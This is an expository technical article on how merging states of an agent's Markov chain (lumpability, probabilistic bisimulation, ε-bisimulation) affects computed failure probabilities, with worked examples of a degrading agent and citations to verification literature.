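# When coarse abstractions of an agent's behaviour preserve its safety properties

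## Agents as Markov chains, and what it means to merge their states

Probabilistic verification uses a mathematical model of a system to calculate how likely the system is to do something its designers want to avoid, such as a robot driving into a hazard or a software agent leaking private data. The usual model is a Markov chain, a random process that moves between states in discrete steps according to fixed probabilities. For an agent in a realistic environment, this chain is usually far too large to analyse, so analysts merge its states into a few groups and calculate the failure probability of the resulting small chain. The result may equal the true failure probability, be close to it, or be badly wrong, depending on which states the analysts merge and which transition probabilities they assign to the small chain.

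### From an agent to a Markov chain

A state describes the agent and its environment at one moment, in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the next moment. This requirement is called the Markov property. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, use the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. Each square is a state, and one of them is labelled "hazard". From its starting square the robot stays put with probability 0.2, moves east with 0.35, south with 0.4 and south-east with 0.05. The transition matrix P has one row per state. Its entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, and every row sums to 1. The probability of a path is the product of the entries along it, so the robot stays put for one step and then moves east with probability 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07.

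The robot's decisions are already inside these numbers. To see how they get there, it helps to take agent and environment apart. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses its next action from its current state. The environment then supplies the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and the action. On a slippery grid, to take an example from Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, the action "right" might lead to the intended tile with probability 0.8 and to a neighbouring one otherwise. An environment of this kind, with the choice of action still open, is a Markov decision process. Fixing the policy closes the choice, and what remains is the induced Markov chain:

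$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Tr(s,a,s').$$

The policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and that action leads to state s′ with probability Tr(s, a, s′). In an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024), the policy picks "up" at position A with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from A to position B with probability 0.2. The Markov chain induced by the policy therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

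The formula holds only if the policy depends only on the current state and the environment's transition probabilities stay fixed. The second condition is easy to overlook. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, and a safety figure from before that change might no longer apply.

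Agents built on language models use their past, so they meet the first condition only if the state includes the past they use. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) calls text generation by such a model a textbook non-Markov process, because each new token (a word or piece of a word) depends on all the tokens before it. It applies the standard remedy of treating the whole history as the state, which requires V^t states for a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of length t. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that a model can read only a limited number of tokens, its context window. The state is the text in the window, and each step appends one token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest. With two symbols and a window of three, this gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, the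 matrix has about 10^9632 non-zero entries. An agent's state contains more than this text. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also includes task state, memory and the history of tool calls.

So the Markov property depends mostly on including enough information in the state, which can make the chain large even for toy problems. In one benchmark from Gross and Spieker's 2024 experiments, a single agent avoids two obstacles on a grid. The induced chain has 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, and building and checking it took 1,325 seconds.

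### The failure probability

Some states are unsafe, and the failure probability is the probability of reaching one of them, either within k steps (the horizon) or ever. Analysts usually make unsafe states absorbing, which means that the chain never leaves them. This does not affect whether a failure occurs, and it means that the chain has failed by step k exactly when its state at step k is unsafe.

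Write x_k(s) for the probability of failing within k steps from state s. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the recursion:

$$x_k(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe}\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is safe and } k=0\\ \sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To fail within k steps from a safe state, the agent must take one step and then fail within the remaining k − 1. A computer can find the probability of failure within k steps by starting with a column vector that has a 1 for each failure state and a 0 for each safe state, and multiplying it k times by the transition matrix P.

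With no time limit, the values x(s) satisfy the same equation without the counter: x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′) for safe states, and x(s) = 1 for unsafe ones. We must also set x(s) = 0 for every state that cannot lead to failure, because the equation for a safe state that the agent never leaves is just x(s) = x(s), which any number satisfies.

Software usually finds these unlimited values by running the k-step recursion until the numbers stop changing much. The k-step values approach the true value from below, so the result can be too low. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small example where the true probability is 0.75, but the two standard programs, PRISM and Storm, both returned 0.7248 with a stopping tolerance of one in a million. Tightening the tolerance to one in a hundred million gave 0.7497. If the target state is unsafe, this error understates the risk even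 before any states are merged. Iterating from above as well as from below gives a guaranteed answer, but took roughly 300,000 iterations in this example.

Some studies of language-model agents measure success rather than failure. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) defines reliability as the probability of reaching a success state within d steps. One minus this probability overstates the chance of failure within d steps, because it also includes runs that are still going.

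### An agent that degrades before it fails

Take an agent with two working conditions, sound (c) and degraded (r), and one failed state F. At each step a sound agent stays sound with probability 0.9 and becomes degraded with probability 0.1. A degraded agent stays degraded with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1. Failure is permanent, and the agent starts out sound. With the states in the order c, r, F:

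$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1&0\\0&0.9&0.1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

From c the recursion gives 0 for one step, since the agent has to degrade first, then 0.01 for two steps, 0.028 for three, 0.052 for four and 0.081 for five. Counting gives a formula for every horizon T. The agent can still be working at step T in two ways. It may never have degraded, which has probability 0.9^T. Or it degraded at exactly one of the T steps and otherwise stayed where it was. There are T possible moments for this, each with probability 0.1 × 0.9^(T−1). Subtracting both from 1 leaves

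$$p(T)=1-0.9^T-0.1\,T\,0.9^{T-1},$$

which is 0.081 at T = 5, 0.264 at T = 10 and 0.966 at T = 50. Over unlimited time the agent fails with certainty, as does any agent whose probability of failing never drops to zero for good and stays above some fixed level. For such agents only a claim with a horizon carries information.

### Dividing the states into blocks

A partition divides the states into disjoint groups, called blocks, and each block becomes one state of the small model. The partition has to keep safe and unsafe states apart. If c and F shared a block, we could not tell from the block whether the agent had failed. Bacci and Parker, whose states are points in a continuous space, label a block as failing if any point in it is a failure, which errs on the side of caution. For the degrading agent, the natural coarse partition has a block W (for "working") containing c and r, and a block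 containing only F.

People who know the domain usually choose the partitions for real agents. In *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitoring system for language-model agents, experts choose which facts matter. For a household robot, one block contains every moment when the stove is off and the agent is in the kitchen, regardless of any other differences between those moments. Searching for the best partition by brute force is infeasible because the number of ways to sort N states into M blocks grows roughly like M^N.

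*Emergent Slow Thinking* gives a reason to expect that much of a language model's huge state space is redundant. It argues that a model with finitely many parameters can encode only a limited number of distinguishable next-token distributions, so many different histories must lead to the same future behaviour. This argument shows that some states are worth merging, but not that a partition by stove and kitchen merges the right ones.

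### The merged process and the merged model

Suppose an observer watches the real agent and records only which block it is in at each step, such as W, W, W, and eventually F. This sequence is the merged process. Because F has its own block, the merged process fails exactly when the agent does. Merging alone therefore leaves the probability of failure by step 5 unchanged at 0.081.

What the merged process generally lacks is the Markov property. If the degrading agent is still working after k steps, it is degraded with probability k/(9 + k), so it fails at the next step with probability 0.1 × k/(9 + k). That is 0 at the start, 0.01 after one step, 0.036 after five and 0.085 after fifty. The block is W every time. (Strictly, this particular process could pass for a Markov chain whose probabilities change from step to step, since an unbroken run of W is the only history that ends in W. No chain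 with a fixed matrix over W and F reproduces it.)

Geiger and Wu (2016) note in *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* that the merged process is generally not Markov of any order, so no fixed number of past blocks is enough to predict the next one. *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022) calls such a process a hidden Markov model, in which an observer sees only a function of the underlying chain's state.

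The merged model is a Markov chain over the blocks, with fixed transition probabilities, that an analyst builds to stand in for the merged process. An analyst can define such a chain for any partition, whether or not it describes the agent's behaviour accurately. Most mistakes about coarse models come from calculating a result with the merged model and reporting it as a property of the merged process.

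Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, set out the usual construction with two extra matrices. The membership matrix Λ has a row for each state and a column for each block, with a 1 where the state belongs to the block and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix A has a row for each block and contains the weights, which are the assumed probabilities of the individual states inside the block. Each row of A sums to 1 and is zero outside its own block, so AΛ is the identity matrix. The merged matrix is then

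$$\Pi = A P \Lambda.$$

The product PΛ adds up, for each state, its probabilities of moving into each block. Multiplying by A averages these sums over the states inside a block. For the degrading agent, with weight w on c and 1 − w on r:

$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}w&1-w&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Pi=\begin{pmatrix}0.9+0.1w&0.1(1-w)\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

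The merged model's failure probability depends on w. The model never fails if all the weight is on c, and fails by step 5 with probability 0.410 if all of it is on r. Equal weights give a failure probability of 0.05 per step and 0.226 by step 5, which is nearly three times the true value. By step 50, the same model underestimates the failure probability, giving 0.923 when the true value is 0.966. The correct weight on c after k steps is 9/(9 + k), which falls from 1 at the start to one half after nine steps, so a fixed w is correct for at most one step. Michel and Siegle make the general point that the probability of moving from one block to another may depend on time, whereas Π does not.

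In applied work, the weights are often implicit. *ProbGuard* estimates its matrix by counting transitions in logs. From the block where the stove is off and the agent is in the kitchen, 31 of 184 recorded moves led to the stove being on, so the entry is 16.85%. This estimate weights the block's underlying states by how often the logged runs visited them, so the true probability can differ in a deployment that visits them in other proportions.

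### Three meanings of "preserve"

Let p be the true failure probability for some starting state and horizon, and let q be the failure probability computed from the merged model. The claim that the merged model preserves the failure probability can mean any of the following.

- Equal: q = p. This holds at every horizon if the partition is lumpable, meaning that all states of a block have the same total probability of moving to each block. The states c and r do not, since only r can fail at the next step.
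- Within a stated error: |q − p| ≤ ε, for an ε that someone has proved.
- Never understated: q ≥ p, with no promise about how far above p the figure lies.

The usual yardstick for the middle meaning is the total variation distance between two probability distributions μ and ν, the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event:

$$d_{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_E|\mu(E)-\nu(E)|=\tfrac12\sum_s|\mu(s)-\nu(s)|.$$

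Michel and Siegle state their bounds in the L1 distance, which is the sum on the right without the factor of one half. Since F is absorbing, the agent has failed by step k exactly when it is in F at step k, so the error in the failure probability is at most the total variation distance at that step. An L1 bound of 0.1 therefore puts q within 0.05 of p. For the degrading agent with equal weights, the true and modelled distributions over blocks at step 5 are 0.290 apart in L1 and 0.145 apart in total variation, which equals the gap between 0.226 and 0.081.

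A safety claim, as Bacci and Parker formulate it, is that the probability of failing within k steps is at most some threshold p_safe from every permitted starting state. The claim holds if q never understates p and is below p_safe, so q need not equal p. A two-sided error bound ε also works, because q + ε is then an upper limit on p, but only if ε is small compared with the threshold. For example, if ε is 0.01, the bound cannot show that the probability of failure is at most 0.001, even when q is zero.

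Proposals for certifying AI systems use the same kind of one-sided bound. Dalrymple and colleagues list a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the safety specification as one possible form of guarantee, and they want the world model to overapproximate possible effects where feasible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) likewise estimates upper bounds on the probability of harm, which a verifier can compare with an acceptable level.

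Putting all the weight on r never understates the degrading agent's risk, but at step 5 it gives 0.410 when the actual risk is 0.081. The agent would therefore be judged to fail a threshold of 0.3 that it meets. Upper bounds alone also can't rank two agents by safety. The agent with the higher bound may be the safer one, so comparing them requires lower bounds too.

A model that is usually close to the full chain, but not guaranteed to be, satisfies none of the three meanings. Gross and Spieker's 2024 experiments include a shortcut that keeps only the policy's most probable action in each state and drops the others, instead of merging states. In a road-crossing game, the shortcut and the full chain both gave a 0.7 probability of reaching the goal. In the game with two obstacles, both gave a 0.84 probability of a collision within the horizon. In a climbing game, the shortcut cut the chain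 from 40,960 states to 8,192 and gave a collision probability of 0.0, while the full chain gave 1.0.

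## Exact lumpability and probabilistic bisimulation

Once an observer knows the current block of a lumpable partition, knowing the agent's precise state as well does not improve a prediction of the next block. In symbols, for any two states s and s′ in the same block and every block B:

$$\sum_{t\in B}P(s,t)=\sum_{t\in B}P(s',t).$$

Kemeny and Snell introduced this condition in 1960. Many authors call such a partition "ordinarily" or "strongly" lumpable, to distinguish it from looser properties with similar names. Two states in the same block can still lead mostly to different states of B, as long as their total probabilities of moving into B are equal.

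### Why a lumpable partition preserves the failure probability

In a lumpable partition, all states of a block have the same row in PΛ, the matrix of each state's probabilities of moving into each block. Writing down this common row once for each block gives the merged matrix Π, and multiplying Π by Λ copies each row back to every state of its block. The partition is therefore lumpable exactly when some matrix Π satisfies

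$$P\Lambda=\Lambda\Pi.$$

For a lumpable partition, PΛ = ΛΠ. Since AΛ is the identity, multiplying both sides on the left by A gives APΛ = Π, whatever weights A contains. An analyst can therefore compute Π without guessing how likely the agent is to be in each state of a block.

The partition must still keep safe and unsafe states apart, which lumpability alone does not ensure. Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* that a single block containing every state always meets the lumpability condition.

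Assume both requirements hold. Let u be the column vector with a 1 for each unsafe state and a 0 for each safe one, and let v be the same vector over blocks. No block mixes safe and unsafe states, so u = Λv. Unsafe states are absorbing, so the true probabilities of failing within k steps are x_k = P^k u, and those of the merged model are y_k = Π^k v. We want to prove that x_k = Λy_k, meaning that every state has exactly the failure probability that the merged model gives for its block.

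For k = 0 the claim is just u = Λv. If it holds for k steps, then

$$x_{k+1}=Px_k=P\Lambda y_k=\Lambda\Pi y_k=\Lambda y_{k+1},$$

so it holds for k + 1 steps, and by induction for every horizon. The proof uses lumpability only once, to replace PΛ with ΛΠ. The result also covers the probability of ever failing, because the k-step values on both sides rise towards their unlimited values as k grows.

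The equality holds for each starting state separately, so it also holds for any probability distribution over starting states. A safety claim about every permitted start requires the equality to hold for each state.

For the degrading agent, with W containing c and r, the product is

$$P\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.9&0.1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows for c and r differ, so no Π exists and the partition is not lumpable. The only other partition that separates F from the working states gives every state its own block, so it does not reduce the number of states.

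Now change the agent so that it fails with probability 0.02 per step whether it is sound or degraded. Let it degrade with probability a and recover with probability b:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.98-a&a&0.02\\b&0.98-b&0.02\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}0.98&0.02\\0.98&0.02\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Pi=\begin{pmatrix}0.98&0.02\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

PΛ does not depend on a or b. The merged model's failure probability, 1 − 0.98^T, is exact at every horizon T, and equals 0.096 at five steps and 0.636 at fifty. These values are the same whether the agent switches between c and r at every step or degrades once and never recovers.

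### When the answer depends on where the agent starts

A merged model can also be exact for a different reason. The weights may matter, but stay correct from one step to the next. The condition for this is

$$\Pi A=AP.$$

Each row of A spreads probability over the states of one block. In the equation ΠA = AP, the right side gives the distribution over all states after the agent takes one step from that starting spread. The left side gives the merged model's prediction: the model moves to a new block according to Π, then spreads the probability over that block according to the weights in A. If the two sides agree for one step, they agree for k steps, because AP^k = Π^k A. But this helps only if the weights are also right at the start, so the agent's starting distribution over states must have the form π₀A, where π₀ is some distribution over blocks. Michel and Siegle call a merged model that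 satisfies ΠA = AP "dynamic-exact", since its steps are exact but its starting distribution may be wrong.

If the weights are equal within each block, the condition becomes a mirror image of ordinary lumpability. All states of a block must receive the same total probability from each block:

$$\sum_{r\in B}P(r,s)=\sum_{r\in B}P(r,s').$$

This is exact lumpability, which Schweitzer introduced in 1984 and Buchholz studied further in 1994. It constrains the probability flowing into the states in a block, whereas ordinary lumpability constrains the probability flowing out of them. The name is misleading, because merging states under ordinary lumpability gives a model that is just as exact. Some authors, including Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2024) in *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups*, also use the term for unequal weights. That paper traces the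 more general version back to Kemeny and Snell.

A small change to the original degrading agent makes it exactly lumpable. Let a degraded agent recover with probability 0.05, stay degraded with probability 0.85 and fail with probability 0.1, and leave the sound state as it was:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1&0\\0.05&0.85&0.1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The probabilities flowing from W into c add up to 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and those flowing from W into r to 0.1 + 0.85 = 0.95. If the agent is equally likely to be sound or degraded, it is still equally likely to be either after one step, provided it has not failed. The merged model with equal weights therefore fails with probability 0.05 per step, and 0.226 by step 5. That figure is exactly right for an agent that starts sound half the time. The partition is not ordinarily lumpable, however, because only r can fail at the next step, and the recursion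 gives very different results for the two starting states:

| Start | True failure probability within 5 steps | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or degraded, each with probability 0.5 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Sound | 0.078 | 0.226 |
| Degraded | 0.375 | 0.226 |

A certificate based on this merged model would have to specify the starting distribution, and someone would have to check that deployments match it. If operators resume the agent from a saved point where it is already degraded, the certified 0.226 understates the risk by 0.15. The model also cannot support a claim about every starting state. An analyst who knows the starting state can put it in its own block, which makes its weight correct automatically, but ΠA = AP then has to hold for the finer partition.

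The original degrading agent, which cannot recover, also satisfies ΠA = AP if all the weight is on the degraded state r. An agent that starts in r stays there until it fails, so the merged model's figure of 0.410 is its true probability of failing by step 5. The figure is not correct for an agent that starts sound.

Kemeny and Snell's weak lumpability is looser still. A chain is weakly lumpable for a partition if at least one starting distribution makes the merged process a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities. Ordinary, or strong, lumpability is equivalent to this holding for every starting distribution. *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* (2010) describes the difference between strong and weak lumpability as one between "for all" and "exists".

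A chain is weakly lumpable if it satisfies ΠA = AP or is ordinarily lumpable, but neither condition implies the other. Michel and Siegle construct a three-state chain that satisfies ΠA = AP with weights of 1/4 and 3/4 and is neither ordinarily nor exactly lumpable. They also construct an ordinarily lumpable chain for which no weights satisfy ΠA = AP. In that chain, the merged model gives the correct probability of each block, but no fixed weights recover the probabilities of the individual states. The block probabilities are enough to compute a failure probability, which depends only on the unsafe block.

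Whether a sequence of partial observations is a Markov chain can depend on the starting state. Suppose an observer sees only the top card of a deck after each shuffle. If each shuffle moves a randomly chosen card to the top, the sequence of top cards is a Markov chain whatever the deck's starting order. If each shuffle instead moves the top card to a random position, Crane and colleagues show that the sequence is a Markov chain when the deck starts in a uniformly random order. It is not a Markov chain when the deck starts in a known order. With four cards in a known order, only the second card can replace the top card on the first shuffle, and it does so with probability 3/4. With a random order, each of the other three cards replaces the top card with probability 1/4.

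Crane and colleagues also explain the difference using an observer who knows the current block. Under ordinary lumpability, learning the exact state would not improve the observer's prediction of future blocks. Under exact lumpability, remembering the past blocks would not improve the observer's guess at the exact state.

For a given starting distribution, a test by Gurvits and Ledoux decides whether the merged process is a Markov chain with fixed probabilities. It checks that all the distributions over a block's states that different histories of blocks can produce give the same probabilities for the next block. There may be infinitely many histories, but the test only has to check vectors that span these distributions, and for N states it finds them in at most N − 1 rounds. The original degrading agent, starting in c, does not pass, because its chance of failing at the next step is 0 after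 one observation of W and 0.01 after two.

*Lumpings of Algebraic Markov Chains arise from Subquotients* (2015) notes that a simple sufficient condition from Kemeny and Snell is of little use for absorbing chains, because it identifies only the stationary distribution as a valid start. This is the distribution that a step of the chain leaves unchanged. In a safety model where the agent eventually fails with certainty, it puts all the probability on failure.

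### Probabilistic bisimulation

Computer scientists arrived at lumpability through Milner's theory of bisimulation, which treats two states of a program as equivalent if each can match every step of the other. Larsen and Skou extended the theory to probabilistic systems in 1991. In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) define a probabilistic bisimulation as an equivalence relation in which related states have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each equivalence class. For a Markov chain, a probabilistic bisimulation is therefore a lumpable partition in which all states in a block have the same labels. Two states are bisimilar if some such partition puts them in the same block.

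Bisimilar states agree on much more than the failure probability. According to Spork and colleagues, they satisfy the same formulas of PCTL*, a logic that combines probability thresholds with operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". For example, a formula can require that, with probability at least 0.99, the agent reaches its goal without first entering a hazard. Formulas can also be nested, as in the requirement that the agent almost surely never reaches a state from which the chance of failing within ten steps exceeds 0.01.

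This holds only for properties that the labels can express. In the modified agent, c and r are bisimilar when the only labels are "working" and "failed". If an auditor also wants to know how often the agent is degraded, they must add "degraded" as a label, and c and r then need separate blocks. Adding labels never makes the partition coarser, so an auditor interested only in the failure probability should label only failures.

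Even then, bisimilarity can be stricter than necessary. Suppose state s always leads to a state from which the agent fails at the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays safe forever. State t leads with probability 0.5 to a state where failure at the next step is certain, and otherwise to permanent safety. From either state, the agent fails at the second step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never fails. Merging s and t leaves every failure probability correct, whatever the weights, but they are not bisimilar, because their successors have different failure probabilities. So lumpability is sufficient but not necessary for q = p.

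### Finding the coarsest partition

Partition refinement algorithms find the smallest exact model by starting with blocks that are too large and splitting them. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model checker PRISM does this. PRISM first groups states by label alone. In each round, it calculates every state's probability of moving into each current block, and splits any block whose states have different probabilities. It stops when a round produces no splits.

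The final partition is lumpable, since otherwise the last round would have split another block. It is also the coarsest lumpable partition that respects the labels. Two states that share a block in any other such partition have equal probabilities of moving into each of its blocks, and hence into any union of its blocks. The initial blocks are such unions, so the first round does not separate the two states. The blocks after that round are therefore also such unions, and the same argument applies to every later round.

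For the original degrading agent, the first round separates c from r, and the algorithm returns the full chain. For the modified agent, the algorithm finds no disagreement and stops with two blocks. An agent that wears out in ten stages, moving to the next stage with probability 0.1 per step and failing after the tenth, takes nine rounds. The first round separates stage ten, the only stage from which the agent can fail in one step. The second separates stage nine, and so on until every stage has its own block. Refinement preserves every difference in how close the agent is to failure, so it can't shrink a model in which all the states differ in this way.

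The splitting itself takes little computation. *Generic Partition Refinement and Weighted Tree Automata* (2018) cites an algorithm that lumps a Markov chain with n states and m transitions in time of order m log n. For Gross and Spieker's obstacle-avoidance chain, m log₂ n is about 12 million, which is small for a computer. This running time leaves little room for improvement, at least for bisimulation without probabilities, where *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) cites a lower bound of order (m + n) log n for algorithms of this type.

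The bigger obstacle is that the standard algorithm needs the full transition matrix as input. Nobody can write down that matrix for a large language model, so lumpability for agents built on one would have to be shown by an argument about their structure. For ΠA = AP with freely chosen weights, ordinary partition refinement does not find the coarsest solution, and Michel and Siegle describe finding one efficiently as an open problem.

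### Why retraining voids the result

Lumpability is a property of the induced Markov chain, and the policy helps to determine that chain. Suppose the agent can work fast or carefully, with these probabilities of failing at the next step:

| | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (c) | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Degraded (r) | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A policy that works fast when sound and carefully when degraded fails with probability 0.02 per step in both conditions. The partition is therefore lumpable, and the merged model gives a 0.096 probability of failure within five steps. Now suppose that further training rewards speed, and the new policy works fast in both conditions, while the environment, states and blocks stay the same. The probability of failure per step is now 0.02 when sound and 0.10 when degraded, so the partition is no longer lumpable. An agent that starts degraded and does not recover now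 fails within five steps with probability 0.410.

The usual definition of bisimulation in reinforcement learning compares states under every action, without reference to a policy. In *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states are bisimilar if each action gives them the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each block. The states c and r fail this demanding condition because working fast is five times as dangerous in r as in c. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) calls the approach pessimistic because it considers even very bad actions, and introduces on-policy bisimulation, which compares states only under the policy the agent follows.

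*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that two states can match under every action and still differ under a particular policy. If each action carries the same risk in both states, but the policy works fast in one and carefully in the other, the agent's behaviour differs between them. A policy can also balance the actions so that states with different risks behave alike, as in the table, where the agent takes more care in r.

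*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off between full and on-policy bisimulation. Full bisimulation can be too strong because it keeps states separate when they differ only under policies the agent may never use, while on-policy bisimulation can be too weak if the policy later changes. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with a related kind of abstraction on an infinite row of positions. If the policy always moves right, the agent sees only zero rewards and the abstraction collapses, but it does not collapse if the policy always moves left.

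A partition remains lumpable after retraining if, under every action, states in the same block have the same probability of moving into each block, and if both the old and the new policy choose actions based only on the current block. Averaging over actions then gives every state in a block the same overall probability of moving into each block. A neural network that receives the full state as input is not guaranteed to meet the second condition. Without that guarantee, an analyst has to repeat the lumpability check after every change to the policy, including changes that involve no training, such as a different sampling temperature for a language model.

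### How small changes destroy lumpability

Lumpability requires exact equality, so an arbitrarily small change in one probability can break it. If the modified agent's chance of failing from r rises from 0.02 to 0.020000001, c and r are no longer bisimilar, and partition refinement separates them. Spork and colleagues note that such changes lead to larger merged models. This is a serious problem when the probabilities are estimated from data, because two states with the same true failure probability will rarely produce exactly the same frequencies in a log. Refinement applied to the estimates may therefore merge almost nothing. Approximate versions of lumpability tolerate small differences.

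Losing exact equality may hardly affect the answer over a fixed horizon. In the modified agent, the extra one in a billion changes the probability of failing within 50 steps by at most 50 in a billion. Over unlimited time, however, a tiny error can change the answer completely. In *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) compare two coins, each tossed until it shows tails. The first always shows heads, and the second shows tails with probability ε on each toss. The starting states are bisimilar when ε is zero, but for any positive ε the probability of eventually seeing tails is 0 for the first coin and 1 for the second.

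An agent that never fails and one that fails with probability one in a million per step differ by only about 0.001 in their probability of failing within a thousand steps, but the second is certain to fail eventually. An analyst whose data contain no failures from either agent might set both probabilities to zero and merge their states. Fatmi and colleagues warn that merging bisimilar states may be dangerous in cases like this.

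Their remedy is a stricter relation, robust bisimilarity. The definition uses two copies of the agent, one starting in s and the other in t. Their random moves can be linked in any way that leaves each copy's own probabilities unchanged. The states s and t are robustly bisimilar if some way of linking the moves brings both copies into the same state with probability 1, with matching labels at every step before that. Fatmi and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two bisimilar states stays close under every sufficiently small change in the transition probabilities if and only if the states are robustly bisimilar. An algorithm can check robust bisimilarity in polynomial time.

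The states c and r of the modified agent pass this test. The analyst can link the moves so that both copies fail together with probability 0.02 at each step, so they eventually meet in F. Two states that each loop back to themselves forever and never fail do not pass, because the copies never meet.

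## Approximate lumpability and ε-bisimulation

Merging two states with almost the same transition probabilities can change the failure probability slightly or substantially, depending on how "almost the same" is defined and how long the agent runs. One plausible definition counts a state from which the agent never fails as similar to one from which it is certain to fail within two steps. A stricter definition bounds the error, but the bound grows with every step.

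### Quasi-lumpability

A partition is quasi-lumpable with tolerance ε if any two states s and s′ in the same block satisfy

$$\Big|\sum_{t\in B}P(s,t)-\sum_{t\in B}P(s',t)\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

for every block B. *Utilizing Network Structure to Bound the Convergence Rate* (2018) calls a chain with such a partition ε-lumpable. With ε = 0 the condition is ordinary lumpability. In the degrading agent, the sound state c and the degraded state r differ by 0.1 in their probabilities of moving into W and into F, so the partition is quasi-lumpable with tolerance 0.1.

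The condition compares one block at a time, so small differences can add up. Suppose the agent can move into any of 1,000 blocks. From s it enters each of the first 500 with probability 0.0015 and each of the others with probability 0.0005, and from s′ these probabilities are swapped. The two states' probabilities of entering any given block differ by only 0.001. But if the agent always fails right after visiting one of the first 500 blocks and never after visiting the others, its failure probability is 0.75 from s and 0.25 from s′.

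Bian and Abate (2017) avoid this in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* by applying the tolerance to every union of blocks. The total variation distance between the two states' distributions over blocks is then at most ε. In the example with 1,000 blocks, this distance is 0.5. For the degrading agent, which has two blocks, it is still 0.1.

### ε-bisimulation

Desharnais, Laviolette and Tracol introduced ε-bisimulation in 2008. It compares states without fixing a partition in advance. In the version that Spork and colleagues use for Markov chains, an ε-bisimulation is a symmetric relation R that pairs only states with the same labels and relates every state to itself. For every related pair s and t and every set A of states, it must satisfy

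$$P(s,A)\le P(t,R(A))+\varepsilon,$$

where P(s, A) is the probability of moving from s into A, and R(A) contains every state that R relates to at least one member of A. Whatever the agent might do from s, it does something similar from t with at least the same probability, minus ε.

An equivalent condition uses two linked copies of the agent, as in the definition of robust bisimilarity. States s and t are ε-bisimilar if the moves of copies starting in s and t can be linked so that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the copies reach two states that are again ε-bisimilar. The copies only have to reach similar states, whereas robust bisimilarity requires them to eventually meet in the same state.

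The states c and r are 0.1-bisimilar. If one copy of the agent starts in c and another in r, both are still working after one step with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 only the copy from r has failed. No smaller ε is enough, because the probability that the agent fails at the next step is 0.1 from r and 0 from c.

### A weaker definition that relates opposites

In 2012, D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen used a looser definition, which Spork and colleagues call approximate probabilistic bisimulation with precision ε. It requires |P(s, A) − P(t, A)| ≤ ε only for sets A that are closed under R, meaning that A contains every state that R relates to one of its members. Checking closed sets is enough for exact bisimulation, so this looks like a natural generalisation.

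An example from Bian and Abate shows what goes wrong. Spork and colleagues use a slightly different version. The example has 101 intermediate states, t₀ to t₁₀₀. An agent in t_k fails at the next step with probability k/100 and otherwise stays safe forever. State s always leads to t₀, and state s′ always leads to t₁₀₀. The relation R relates s to s′, and each intermediate state to its neighbours.

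Neighbouring intermediate states count as similar at a precision of 0.01 because their probabilities of failing differ by 0.01. A closed set that contains one intermediate state must therefore contain its neighbours, and so all 101. The agent moves into this set with probability 1 from both s and s′, so s and s′ also count as similar. Yet the agent never fails from s, and is certain to fail within two steps from s′. It never visits the states t₁ to t₉₉, which connect the two extremes, from either s or s′. The same construction works for any ε above zero if there are enough intermediate states.

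No ε-bisimulation with ε below 1 can relate s and s′. For ε = 0.01, take A to be the single state t₁₀₀. The only states similar to t₁₀₀ are itself and t₉₉. The agent moves from s′ to t₁₀₀ with probability 1, but it never moves from s to either of these states.

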